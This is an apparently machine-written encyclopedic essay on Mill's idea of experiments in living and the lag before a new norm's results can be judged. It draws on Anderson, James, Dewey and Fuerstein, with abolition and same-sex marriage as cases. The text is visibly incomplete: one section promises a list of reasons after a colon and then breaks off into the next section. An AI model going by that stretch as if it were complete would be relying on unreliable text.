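# Experiments in living and the time needed to learn from new norms

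## What an experiment in living is

An experiment in living is a way of life that people adopt and whose worth can be judged by its results. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill introduced the idea in *On Liberty* (1859), though his own phrase in the central passage is "experiments of living". Philosophers have since used it to describe one way of testing whether a moral rule is good, in which some people live by the rule and they and their neighbours look at the results. This takes time, because a change in how people marry, work or bring up children has some effects within weeks and others only when those who made the change have grown old, or when their children have grown up. A whole society may therefore change its ways before anyone can see how the change turns out, a difficulty that Mill touched on but did not treat at length.

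### Mill's proposal and its limit

Mill came to the idea through his defense of free speech in his second chapter. He begins the third by asking whether the same reasons apply to what people do. He thinks they do. People are fallible, most of their truths are half-truths, and their agreement is worth little unless they reached it by freely comparing opposite opinions. So if it is useful for imperfect people to hold different opinions, it is also useful for them to live in different ways, and the worth of these ways "should be proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try them". "Proved" probably keeps some of its older sense of "tested".

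The obvious alternative to this method is to follow custom, which already reflects the experience of many people. Mill accepts that customs are "presumptive evidence" of what experience has taught others, and that young people should learn what that experience has established. But he objects that the people who handed down a custom may have had too narrow an experience, or may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, the custom may not suit a person whose character or circumstances are unusual. And someone who follows a good and suitable custom only because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in judging what is best. By this argument, even a society with the best customs would still need people who choose them.

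Mill writes that only a few people make experiments that would improve on established practice if others adopted them, but that without those few human life would become "a stagnant pool". He therefore wants the freest possible scope for uncustomary things, so that it may "in time appear" which of them deserve to become customs. He does not say how long this takes, though a great deal depends on it. Mill adds that people differ in what suits them, just as they differ in which boots fit them. An experiment can go well for one person and badly for another, so a good result in one life is not enough to justify a rule for everybody.

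People are free to experiment with how they live as long as they do not harm others. Philosophers call this limit the harm principle. It allows people to restrain someone's conduct to prevent harm to others, but not merely because they dislike it or think it foolish. In Mill's example, newspapers may freely print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who delivers the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Mill holds that people who try out a new way of life must likewise do so at their own "risk and peril".

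Ten (2008), in *Mill's On Liberty*, sets out the three areas that Mill reserves for liberty: thought and its expression, tastes and pursuits, and combining with others for any purpose that harms no one. Those who combine must be adults who have not been forced or deceived. Without this last freedom, people could not try out shared rules. The age condition raises a problem because many of the rules people want to try concern families, and the children who grow up under such a rule have not agreed to it.

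### Norm, trial, results, lag and verdict

Suppose the thirty people in an office answer work messages in the evening. No contract requires this, but anyone who stops answering at six soon notices that colleagues mind. That expectation is a norm, meaning any shared rule or expectation about how people should act, whether or not it is law. The staff then agree not to send or answer messages after six. Adoption is the spread of a norm through a population, measured as the share of people who live by it. If twenty-four of the thirty keep to the new rule, adoption is 80 per cent.

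The office has begun an experiment in living. When such an experiment is used to test a norm, it is a trial, and its results are the norm's effects on the people who live by it, including how they come to feel about it. Some results appear within a month. For example, people may sleep better, and a client who wants answers at nine in the evening may go to another firm. Others take far longer, such as whether twenty years of free evenings give people more friends at sixty or closer relationships with their grown children.

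The lag is the time between adopting a norm and being able to observe its main results. For the six o'clock rule, the lag is weeks if the main results are sleep and lost clients, but decades if they are friendship and family. People therefore have to decide which of a norm's results matter most before they can state its lag, and the staff may well disagree about that.

A verdict is a judgement of a norm based on its observed results. A manager who calls the rule lazy on the day it starts, or a colleague who calls it humane that day, has not given a verdict. Moral learning is broader, and means revising a moral belief or norm for the better in response to experience or argument. If someone persuades the staff that evening messages treat their private time as the firm's property, and they change the rule for that reason, the staff may have learned something before any results come in.

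### One person's life and a shared arrangement

Suppose that only one of the thirty stops answering at six. She is testing her own way of life, and she will learn whether quiet evenings suit her. She will also miss the decisions that the other twenty-nine make at nine o'clock. That disadvantage comes mostly from being the only one, so her experience is a poor guide to what would happen if everybody stopped. Her trial can also make the change look better than it would be for everyone. She may lose no clients because her colleagues cover for her, but nobody would be left to cover if the whole office went home. A shared arrangement therefore has to be tried by people who share it.

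Most of what Mill says about experiments in the third chapter concerns individuals and matters that "do not primarily concern others". Some commentators go further and treat his own upbringing as the model case, a reading that Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, finds strikingly first-personal. But Mill considered shared arrangements elsewhere, above all in his writings on socialism. A contributor to Liberty Fund's online forum *Liberty Matters* (2015) collects the conditions Mill set in *Principles of Political Economy*. Mill held that every variety of socialism has a just claim to "opportunity of trial", provided that those who try it do so voluntarily, on a moderate scale and at no risk to outsiders, and that a scheme that works should spread by example.

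Mill returned to the point in *The Difficulties of Socialism* (1879). Some socialists proposed schemes that people could introduce step by step, beginning with a select population, and he wrote that such a scheme "can prove its capabilities by trial". The revolutionary socialists instead wanted a central authority to take over the whole country's productive resources. In *Chapters on Socialism*, the larger work that includes this text, Mill objected that they would replace the old rule with the new "at a single stroke", on the basis of a private opinion not yet confirmed by experiment. His objection is to imposing the scheme before testing it, so it would hold even if the scheme were a good one.

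The philosopher Ryan Muldoon puts shared arrangements at the centre of experiments in living. In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (2015), he starts from the pressure to conform, which he takes to be Mill's basic problem, and uses it to explain how people can justify their political life to one another. He bases this justification on people's ability to reject consensus views and try alternatives, whereas philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls look for reasons that all citizens share.

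In passages that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon argues that trials explore conceptions of the right as well as conceptions of the good. A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life worth living, and a conception of the right is a view of what people may fairly demand of one another. In the office, whether free evenings make for a better life is a question about the good, while whether colleagues may expect a reply at nine in the evening is a question about the right, which no one can explore alone. Trials of this sort are collective, since a diverse population uses them to find new ways of living together, and continuous, since people do not settle the rules at one moment of agreement. For Muldoon, their purpose is discovery, including discovery of why some existing arrangements work as well as they do. His later book, *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, extends this into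 a procedure for repeatedly revising a society's rules and describes justice as a trajectory with no end state.

In a symposium on *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Scott describes how Muldoon imagines such experiments working in practice. A group says what it wants to try and what it would pay for the chance. If a large enough coalition supports the idea, the state funds it on a small scale. The group then shows, or fails to show, that the idea deserves wider support. This is close to what Mill asked for in the case of socialism, with public money added.

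In a review of *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Frazer (2017) objects to extending Mill's idea to political experiments. Frazer argues that Mill kept experiments with a high chance of failure within the private sphere, where individuals who know the risks choose to run them. Political experiments put many people at risk who never had the opportunity to consent, and a society may correct its failures too late to compensate the victims, or after they are dead. This reading of Mill is a little too strict, since he warmly welcomed trials of socialism by volunteers, but the warning is sound. The trials Mill approved differ from those Frazer fears because the participants consented, and a collective trial can also be limited to people who consent.

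Consent is harder to secure than it looks, though. In *Perspectives That Matter*, Fumagalli (2019) doubts that people can easily leave an arrangement, and points out that vulnerable members of a group may face heavy social penalties for breaking its informal rules. This affects what an experiment can teach us as well as whether it is fair. If the six employees who dislike the new rule cannot afford to resign, their staying is not evidence about whether the rule is good for them.

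The philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a different doubt in the same symposium. As Scott reports it, explorers can make discoveries together only if they agree to some extent on the landscape and on what counts as a discovery, and people with radically diverse perspectives lack that agreement. If one employee counts hours of sleep and another counts clients, the office may have plenty of results but no verdict that all thirty accept.

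### The argument about time

If people are to revise their rules again and again in the light of experience, the results of one round have to reach them before they settle the next. Nothing guarantees that this will happen. The worry takes four steps:

1. People can judge some norms only by their results.
2. Many of those results appear only after decades.
3. A population can adopt a norm in less time than that.
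4. So a society can commit itself to norms that it has no evidence about.

Premise 1 is weaker than Mill's own view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he held that all genuine knowledge, including ethical knowledge, comes from observation and experience. The argument does not need that view. A reader who thinks we can know torture is wrong without a trial can still accept that reflection alone will not reveal how twenty years of free evenings affect a marriage. The argument does require at least some norms to have three features at once: people can judge them only by their results, the results come late, and the norms spread before the results appear. If norms with late results always spread slowly, or if people could always judge them on other grounds, the conclusion would not follow.

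Mill used clothing fashion as an example of rapid adoption. People in his day had given up the fixed costumes of their ancestors, but they still had to dress like everyone else, and the fashion might change once or twice a year. Public opinion, he wrote, "does not preclude change, provided all change together". He reasoned that such change cannot come from a judgement about beauty or convenience, because everybody would not adopt the same idea at one moment and abandon it at another.

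A norm that spreads this way also removes a source of evidence. Mill thought that people generally first notice the faults of their own type when they see how others differ from them. Once every office in a city has adopted the six o'clock rule, nobody there can see how people at a nearby office fare without it.

In the conclusion, "no evidence" means no evidence about the main results, though early results may well be available. "Commit" means that going back has become hard, so an office that can easily drop its rule has not committed itself to much. "Can" means only that this is possible, so how often societies do it is a question of fact. The following sections test each premise in turn and discuss whether artificial intelligence might speed up the adoption of norms more than it speeds up learning about them.

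This differs from the complaint that people change their norms too hastily to think, because thinking and testing teach different things. In Ten's account, Mill wants people to hear the case against their beliefs from those who really hold the opposing view, in its most persuasive form. The thirty employees could do that for a year and settle whether the rule is fair and who should make up for the lost clients, but they would still not know how the rule's followers will be living at sixty. Debating longer would not tell them unless somebody lived by the rule in the meantime.

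Old norms can lack evidence in the same way. People had had many centuries to discuss the legal subordination of women to men when Mill attacked it in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He argued that its defenders could not claim that experience supported it, because nobody had ever tried any other system.

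## How living by a norm can test it

The claim that people can judge some norms only by their results is true only if results can bear on moral questions. How they can is not obvious, because someone can accept all the facts a trial produces, such as how long people sleep or how often they quarrel, and still ask whether the norm is right. Experience did change Mill's moral theory when he was young, and he left a detailed record of it.

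### Mill's crisis as a trial

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took up this case in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991). As Schliesser describes her paper, she treats Mill's life as a valid test of Jeremy Bentham's conception of the good. Bentham founded utilitarianism, which holds that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness. He thought that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that pleasures differ in amount but not in quality. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* takes its title from the slogan that sums up his view, that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry. On this view, if the two give equal pleasure, nothing about the poem makes it more fitting to enjoy.

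Mill's father, James Mill, combined this view with the theory that people love or hate a thing because education or experience has attached pleasant or painful ideas to it. A good education should therefore attach pleasure to whatever benefits people in general, and James Mill set out to give his son one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, the boy began Greek at three and political economy at thirteen. His father ran this experiment on him, so it fails the condition of consent that Mill later set for trials.

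Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that he first read Bentham in the winter of 1821 and from then on identified his own happiness with reforming the world. This worked for several years. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and answered no. He lost his desire for everything, including the general good. He went on working through the winter by force of habit, and afterwards he could remember almost nothing of that year's speeches at his debating society.

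The psychology he had learned did explain this, at least to him. Praise, blame, reward and punishment had artificially linked his pleasures to the general good, and his habit of analysing everything had worn the links away. But the same psychology gave him no hope of a cure, because he could think of nothing that would form new links in a mind like his. He still believed that sympathy with other people was the surest source of happiness, though believing this did not make him feel that sympathy.

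Mill's recovery began by accident, within about six months, when he was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel and cried at a passage in which a boy, after his father's death, resolves to be everything to his family. Byron's poetry, which he had tried at his lowest point, had made him worse. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems expressed the feelings that natural beauty stirred in the poet. He concluded that a person who cultivated such feelings had nothing to fear from the habit of analysis.

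Anderson draws a general test from this. A conception of the good has to give a person an understanding of herself that she finds compelling, so that it has authority over how she acts. It also has to resolve her predicament and explain it, including why she fell into crisis and why she recovered. The theory Mill learned from Bentham and his father passed only part of this test, since it could explain his crisis but gave him no way out of it. His revised view did better. He still held that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct, but he now thought that people find it only by aiming at something else and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellect. He recommended this theory only to people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, whom he took to be the great majority.

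The trial was slow. Mill's crisis came almost five years after he first read Bentham, and he didn't read Wordsworth until almost seven years after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the whole crisis to 1826–1830, and if the trial began with the Greek lessons, it lasted about two decades. Yet this was close to the easiest possible case, because Mill watched his own feelings carefully and needed nobody else to agree with him.

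Anderson's test also has gaps. Mill found the fault in his theory because he collapsed. If the theory had left him mildly dissatisfied for fifty years, there might have been no crisis and so no test. A comforting but false doctrine could also pass, because converts may find it compelling and feel that it explains and ends their troubles. Mill compared his low state to that of Methodist converts when first convinced of their sin. The test is therefore better at rejecting a conception of the good than at confirming one. Since it concerns what is good for one person, it cannot settle what people may fairly demand of one another.

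### What a result counts against

Mill's reasoning resembles the way scientists test a hypothesis. Someone who lives by a norm N also makes assumptions A about herself and her circumstances. N and A together lead her to expect some result R.

1. If N is a good norm and A is true, living by N will bring about R.
2. She lives by N, and R does not come about.
3. So either N is not a good norm or A is false.

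Step 3 leaves open which of the two is wrong. Mill could have blamed his nerves, his father's teaching methods, the psychology of association or Bentham's theory of the good, and he could not tell from the crisis alone which was at fault. Once he recovered, he also knew what had helped. Rest had done nothing for him, but poems that cultivated his feelings had restored him, so neglect of feeling was a more likely cause than tired nerves. Anderson therefore has good reason to require an explanation of the recovery as well as the crisis.

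When the expected result does come about, it supports the norm only to the extent that a bad norm would have been less likely to produce it. In terms of odds:

odds that N is good, after seeing R = odds before × (probability of R if N is good ÷ probability of R if N is bad)

Suppose a member of the office staff thinks the six o'clock rule is as likely to be good as bad, and everyone sleeps better in the first month. Suppose also that this would happen nine times in ten under a good rule and, because many people enjoy a change at first, six times in ten under a bad one. Her odds that the rule is good should then move from 1:1 to 3:2, or 60 per cent. Most of what happens in a first month is similarly weak evidence.

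In these examples, the results bear on the norm because they test a factual expectation, about Mill's happiness or the staff's sleep. In their draft paper *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) argue that experience can also change a moral belief when every factual expectation turns out to be correct. Alice asks a friend how she looks in an unflattering new dress. The friend would normally lie, but this time he tells the truth, and he predicts correctly that she will be a little hurt, thank him and change her clothes. He has learned nothing new about Alice, but he may find that he does not feel he has done wrong, and so become less sure that he ought to lie in such cases.

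Popper and Hänni call this a moral experiment, because the friend forms a moral hypothesis, acts on it and revises his belief. They treat the feeling that an act was wrong as fallible and possibly biased evidence about morality. They try not to depend on any one theory of what morality is. Someone who thinks moral facts exist independently of us can say that the friend has perceived one, while someone who denies this can say that the friend has found out what he cares about.

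Popper and Hänni separate moral experiments from experiments in living, which they think are mostly about matters of fact, such as whether people of a certain sort are happier in a certain profession, and are usually larger in scale. The two also differ in their effects on others. Mill thought that society could easily bear the inconvenience of experiments that mainly concern those who make them, whereas a moral experiment typically risks wronging someone. Popper and Hänni grant that the line is blurred, and the office example fits both descriptions. An employee who ignores a worried client at eight in the evening may feel within the hour that she has let him down, but she can only learn much later whether her free evenings make for a better life. The argument about time therefore concerns the part of a trial that resembles an experiment in living.

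### James and Dewey on testing the rules of a society

Mill was testing a view of what was good for him. The American philosopher William James extended the idea to the rules that whole societies live by. James begins *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891) by claiming that ethics can have no final truth, any more than physics can, "until the last man has had his experience and said his say". He bases this on the view that things are good because some being feels them to be good or wants them, so nothing would be better than anything else in a world without minds. He infers that every demand has some claim on us. But the world cannot satisfy all demands at once, so he concludes that the best act is the one that satisfies as many as it can and causes the least dissatisfaction.

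If James is right, nobody can work out the best arrangement by reasoning alone, because nobody knows in advance what everyone will want and how their wants will conflict. He wrote that the reformers of his day and the conservatives who resisted them were deciding by "actual experiment" how people could gain and keep the most good. The reformers included socialists, prohibitionists, free-lovers and opponents of animal experiments. Observers have to judge these experiments afterwards, by finding "how much more outcry or how much appeasement comes about". James thought societies had come to abandon judicial torture, polygamy and slavery in this way. He gave existing customs the benefit of the doubt because they had survived the same process, but he held that anyone may break a rule for the sake of a better one if he is willing to stake his life and character on it.

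This measure works badly for norms with a long lag. James assures the philosopher who makes a bad mistake that "the cries of the wounded will soon inform him of the fact". That is true when a rule hurts people quickly and they are free to protest, but not when the harm appears thirty years later or people have adjusted so well that they no longer complain. James's opening claim allows for a much longer wait, and he adds that the hypotheses people adopt in the meantime, and the acts these prompt, help to determine what the last man will say. A norm can therefore change the people who will eventually judge it.

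John Dewey, another American philosopher, described the procedure more exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he distinguished valuing a thing, which can be as simple as reaching for it, from judging whether to value it. People need to make such judgements when their habits or impulses run into trouble. Suppose a woman who likes ice cream discovers that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind, and she imagines how each would turn out. When she chooses the lactose-free kind, she is predicting that eating it will have certain consequences and that she will value them. She can test this prediction by eating it.

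For Dewey, a value judgement is therefore a tool for redirecting conduct, and people can assess it like other tools. They can ask whether it solves the problem that prompted it, whether its side-effects are acceptable, and whether another judgement would have worked better. The staff who adopt the six o'clock rule to sleep better have to consider the lost clients as well as the sleep, and ask what would have happened under a later cut-off or a rota for urgent messages.

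James listens for complaints, but Dewey asks people to revise their judgements in light of the widest consequences for everyone. Dewey's test can therefore catch harms that nobody has complained of, though somebody still has to look for them. He also suggests when a test is complete. In his account, an experienced taster has tried enough things of a kind to be justifiably confident that no further feature or consequence would reverse her liking. The woman with the ice cream can reach that confidence in an afternoon, but parents who bring up their children under a new norm have to wait at least until the children have grown up, and may not reach it even then.

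Dewey thought that people could still act in the meantime, as long as they held their value judgements provisionally. He objected to traditional morality because it demands unquestioning obedience, which prevents people from trying other ways to live and learning which are better. Mill made the same complaint about custom, but for Dewey even the best-confirmed judgement remains open to revision.

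### The standard for judging results

This assumes that people can recognise a good result. A critic may reply that results show nothing without a standard for judging them, and that the standard is often what people disagree about. The office faced this problem when one employee judged the results by hours of sleep and another by the number of clients.

Robert Owen, a manufacturer who later became a socialist, ran the mill village of New Lanark on the principles of what Schliesser calls "a kind of mitigated Benthamite". He gave his workers better housing, schooling and public lectures, and he raised the age at which children began work because he thought they would become more productive adults with longer working lives. He presented the village as an experiment on his principles rather than on the villagers, and he claimed that more than twenty years of experience had proved them. New Lanark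 was very profitable. Bentham's principles appeared to succeed there and to fail in Mill's case, largely because Owen looked for orderly, productive and generous workers, while Mill asked whether he had anything to live for. Owen's results are also hard to assess because he published no data that others could check.

The critic is right that results need interpreting, but people can often do this without agreeing on an outside standard, because a theory can fail by its own. Bentham's theory made happiness the measure of everything, and Mill still accepted that measure when he gave up the way of life he had built on the theory. Similarly, if the staff adopted the six o'clock rule to protect family life and most of them spent the evenings alone with their phones, even the rule's supporters would have to count that against it.

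A second reply, from Dewey, is to judge a new norm by whether it solves the problem that made people reconsider their habits. Later philosophers have developed this idea. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a social technology that people first developed to remedy failures of altruism, in which they did not respond to one another's needs. He counts a change as progress when it helps ethics do its job better. One objection is that the original job of ethics may not determine what counts as success today. Amanda Roth, in *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012), stays closer to Dewey and ties progress to resolving the problems people face. Her approach does not depend on a claim about origins, but people can disagree about what their problems are. For example, someone who thinks that evenings belong to the firm may see staff who want them free as the problem.

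In *Critique of Forms of Life*, the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi treats ways of living as attempts to solve problems, and she judges them by whether they allow people to learn from their failures. Because this standard concerns the process rather than the outcome, it can be applied before the results are in. Nobody can yet say how the six o'clock rule will affect the staff at sixty, but people can already see whether colleagues who dislike it are free to say so, and whether the firm would change it if their objections were right. However, the standard does not show whether the rule is good, since even a society with excellent habits of learning has nothing to learn from until the results arrive.

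The objection therefore limits premise 1 but does not defeat it. People can learn a good deal about a norm from the results of a trial when they share a standard, or when the norm's supporters have committed themselves to one. Otherwise, a trial may narrow the disagreement but will not produce a verdict that everyone accepts.

### Whether thinking could replace the trial

Philosophers usually test moral claims by argument and by imagining cases, and for some norms this is enough. James, for example, imagines that millions of people could be permanently happy, but only if a lost soul lived in lonely torture. He thinks we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept the bargain, and nobody would need to try it first. He also doubts that consequences explain why some conduct strikes us as mean or vulgar. Premise 1 concerns only some norms, so the harder question is whether careful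 thought is enough to test those norms too.

Popper and Hänni argue that it could not. Part of their evidence comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They cite two small studies, one in which people made the choice in virtual reality and another in which they believed they were deciding whether one real mouse or five would get an electric shock. In both, people were more willing to sacrifice the one than in a purely hypothetical case. This shows that people choose differently when a case seems real, but not that they choose better. Popper and Hänni knew of no experiment that tested whether facing a real dilemma changes how a person handles the next one.

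Their other reasons concern the way thought experiments work, and I find these more persuasive as stated without the trolley data:

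## The end of slavery and same-sex marriage as collective trials

Mill tested Bentham's theory of the good by living by it, and he both suffered the results and judged them. A society that tests a norm has no single judge like this. A new law binds its opponents as well as its supporters, and the people who assess it include some who profited from the old law and others who know nobody living under the new one. Elizabeth Anderson has studied how societies reach a judgement in these conditions, mainly through the history of abolition. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can tell that a change of norms was an improvement without assuming so. She looks at how the change came about. If people arrived at the new norm through learning or discovery, that gives some reason to think it better than the old one. She names two ways of learning, reducing bias and experiments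 in living, and illustrates both with examples from abolition.

### Predictions about free labour

In *Democratic Experiments*, the philosopher Michael Fuerstein summarises Anderson's findings about Britain. Defenders of slavery there predicted that abolition would stop economic progress, because they assumed that freed slaves would work only until they had enough to live on. This assumption depended on the belief that black people were naturally lazy and cared little for any comfort beyond subsistence.

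In the Prindle Institute podcast *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson describes the many volumes in which American slaveholders also claimed that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, because an owner did not throw his slaves out when the price of cotton fell. British slaveholders told critics that their slaves were a contented peasantry. Abolitionists used the word too, according to *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020), and hoped that freed people would become peasants. Neither side had smallholders or tenant farmers in mind, so neither foresaw how many freed people would want their own land.

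Some opponents of slavery shared the economic fear. The French philosopher Condorcet condemned slavery in 1781 but, as Anderson tells it, thought immediate abolition would wreck the economy and cost slaveholders their fortunes. He proposed gradual abolition, which would have kept most people born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. Most Latin American countries later chose gradual abolition too, partly to win slaveholders' agreement.

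### What replaced slavery

Abolition ended the ownership of people but left open whether a former slave could leave an estate, refuse a contract or farm for himself. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labour systems that followed as experiments and asks what people at the time thought they were testing. These systems lacked the safeguards that Mill wanted, and the freed people had not volunteered for them. But both sides had made predictions that people could now check.

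In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people rose in 1791, and French commissioners proclaimed emancipation two years later. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who came to govern the colony, needed exports to pay for his army. In 1800 he ordered plantation workers to stay on their estates under military discipline, in return for a share of the crop. Several of Haiti's rulers tried similar measures after independence in 1804, and a Rural Code of 1826 again tied workers to estates. The code largely failed because people preferred to farm their own small plots and the state could not stop them.

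Britain replaced slavery in most of its Caribbean colonies in 1834 with a system called apprenticeship. Former slaves had to keep working for their former owners without wages for most of the week, in return for food, housing, clothing and medical care. They could buy their way out. The Crown sent magistrates to oversee the system, but the local justices who ran the workhouses were often planters. Apprentices resisted, abolitionists in Britain campaigned against the system, and it ended in 1838, two years early. Many freed people then left the estates.

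After 1865, planters and federal officials in the United States expected freed people to sign yearly contracts, often for supervised gang work much like that under slavery. Southern states passed Black Codes, which let courts fine unemployed people as vagrants and hire them out to employers. Freed people refused gang work where they could and asked for land. Sharecropping, in which a family worked a separate plot and gave the landowner part of the crop, was partly a compromise between freed people and planters. It let families organise their own working day, though many fell into lasting debt.

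Anderson concludes that in all these cases the freed people's participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists would have reached by moral argument alone. She also thinks the struggle over terms shaped what people understood freedom to mean and partly corrected racist ideas about black workers. The British case fits her claim well. Parliament had designed apprenticeship as a reasonable transition, but within four years it was clear that the people living under it did not regard it as freedom. The American case fits less well, since freed people could contest the terms of their work but often lacked the power to change them.

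### How long the results took to change opinion

The change in opinion has no single date, and evidence from one society took a long time to persuade people in another. Haiti's former slaves had defeated the armies of Spain, Britain and France by 1804. Davis (2007), a historian of slavery, notes that white Americans, including those who later celebrated national liberation in Greece and Latin America, gave them little applause.

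British emancipation was easier to treat as a test, and people drew opposite conclusions from it. In 1850, sixteen years after it began, David Christy addressed Ohio's constitutional convention as an agent of the American Colonization Society, which sent free black Americans to Africa. The full published title of his talk, which begins *A Lecture on the Present Relations of Free Labor to Slave Labor*, refers to an outline of "the commercial failure of West India emancipation". In the 1850s, antislavery Republicans such as the newspaper editor Horace Greeley pointed to British emancipation as a model of efficient free labour.

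Some facts supported Christy. Encounter Books' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* describes how former slaves left to grow food on unsettled land, how the sugar estates became less productive and profitable, and how free labour cost the planters more than slavery had. Fuerstein reports Anderson's finding that pay alone could get people to do enough work, and that prosperity came to depend less on plantation labour as industry grew. That may be true of the British economy as a whole, but it oversimplifies what happened in the sugar islands. Planters there who judged the experiment by sugar output could in good faith call it a failure, even though families growing their own food could call it a success.

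The United States abolished slavery in 1865, thirty-one years after British emancipation began, and did so through a civil war rather than general agreement about the evidence. Brazil kept slavery until 1888. Much of this delay had little to do with the time needed for results to appear, because the results that mattered most to the freed people were visible within a few years. People who could ignore those results, or consider only exports, took much longer to change their minds.

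### Why argument had not been enough

Anderson attributes the delay to bias in the people judging slavery. People had argued about slavery for generations, and argument could sway individuals. She opens the 2014 lecture with a slaveholder named Brisbane, who was shaken in 1835 by the reasoning of the moral philosopher Francis Wayland. But most slaveholders knew the arguments and kept their slaves, and many sincerely believed they were doing right. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), Anderson argues that appeals to the Golden Rule made so little difference in America because power biases moral judgement. Powerful people write the rules, can force others to comply, and seldom have to listen to anyone who objects. They can therefore reason carefully and still reach conclusions that suit them.

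Anderson's evidence includes Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights at once but was content to let slaves wait. She infers a racial bias. A defender of Condorcet could reply that his reason was economic, since giving women the vote would not bankrupt anyone, while freeing slaves at once might. But he still gave much weight to the owners' losses and little to decades of unpaid labour, as one would expect of someone who mixed with people like the owners and had little contact with slaves.

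Anderson compares the remedy with the placebo-controlled trial, which medical researchers use to stop their hopes from affecting the result. Moral inquiry needs procedures of its own, and the most important is to include the people whom a rule burdens. Anderson holds that the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could accept together. To find out whether people can accept a rule, it helps to see what they do when they live under it. Enslaved people broke tools, left plantations without passes and fled north. Free workers did not go south in any numbers to seek masters, as at least some should have if slaves had been better off than Northern workers.

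Slaveholders could dismiss a single escape, so Anderson gives great weight to mass action. Petitions, sugar boycotts and, a century later, the strikes and boycotts of the civil rights movement made it hard for powerful people to ignore the objection and carry on as usual. This part of her case is less secure, because large numbers of people have also marched for bad causes, and the size of a protest is evidence of how much people object but not that their objection is justified. Mass action is also unavailable to infants, animals and people not yet born, yet some laws protect all three, so moral change must sometimes come by another route. Where a norm mainly affects future children, others have to speak for them, and those others may also be biased.

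### What people can learn only after a norm has changed

Anderson's account is mostly about testing expectations, such as whether freed people would work. Fuerstein thinks that changing a norm can also change people's feelings. He draws on Dewey, whose method asks people to imagine the consequences of an act, and notes that they respond with feelings partly learned from those around them. He also cites psychological research finding that positive personal contact with a group increases people's capacity to empathise with its members, that friendships across groups reduce anxiety and hostile attitudes, and that racially integrated schooling is associated with lower implicit bias in children.

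Fuerstein argues that norms and institutions largely determine who meets whom, and on what terms. These meetings shape how people picture one another's concerns, which in turn affects how they judge the norms. A norm can therefore sustain the feelings that make it seem right. Under slavery, white people mostly dealt with black people as owners or overseers, and such shallow, degrading relationships made it easier to overlook what slavery did. Similarly, rich people may oppose redistributive taxation because they think the poor are lazy, and they may think so partly because unequal incomes have led them to live apart from the poor.

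If Fuerstein is right, debate under the old norm lacks evidence that more debate cannot supply, because some of that evidence consists of relationships that do not exist yet. People cannot fill the gap with imagination either, because the feelings they already have shape how they imagine strangers. Fuerstein concludes that a society must sometimes change first and agree later. The United States Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954 despite massive opposition, which declined only over many years.

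Fuerstein calls such a change a democratic experiment, meaning a deliberate change in social practice, made under democratic conditions, that aims to resolve a complaint and help citizens judge it better. People who suffer under a norm begin to discuss why. They win some allies, use whatever legislative, judicial or social power they have, and often start small, in one workplace or classroom. Public debate about the results then helps decide whether the change lasts. Majorities need not approve each step in advance, which worries liberals who think that power should rest on reasoned consent. Fuerstein replies that the change can last only if it wins over most of its opponents under free conditions. He also accepts that reformers must respect individual rights, and that a law on same-sex marriage can exempt churches that do not wish to perform the weddings.

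A harder problem is that the same mechanism could make a bad norm look good. Fuerstein imagines a movement for even worse segregation. If it succeeded, white people would have even less contact with black people and might find segregation more just. He argues that in a democracy, some of the people a bad norm hurts will probably recognise the harm, say so and gather support, so the norm will tend not to last. He also argues that a good change will tend to last because it brings people into contact, and they then understand one another better.

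The answer works only while people can still recognize that a norm harms them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) discusses a difficulty that Philip Kitcher raised about his own theory, which is that people sometimes accept the restrictions that others place on them. Women who have grown up believing that certain ambitions are not for them may not complain, and even sympathetic men may then conclude that all is well. Kitcher recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time even when nobody challenges them. Fuerstein's democracy would need similar reviews. Fuerstein also says that the changes in belief his account relies on can take several generations, so a bad norm could last a long time before opposition removed it.

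### Twenty years of same-sex marriage

Fuerstein's main case is same-sex marriage, where most of the change happened within one generation. In 2004, the year Massachusetts became the first state to allow it, 31 per cent of Americans were in favour and 60 per cent against, according to a Pew poll cited in the Los Angeles Times' *These researchers examined 20 years of data on same-sex marriage* (2024). Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues, in *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage* (2024), note that a majority still opposed it in 2010 and that over 70 per cent supported it by 2021. The Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

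The law also changed in steps, which gave couples several arrangements to compare. Denmark created registered partnerships with most of the rights of marriage in 1989, and the Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001. In the United States, Hawaii offered a limited status in 1997, and Vermont later created civil unions with nearly all the rights that a state can give. Where they could choose, both same-sex and different-sex couples were much more likely to marry than to take an alternative.

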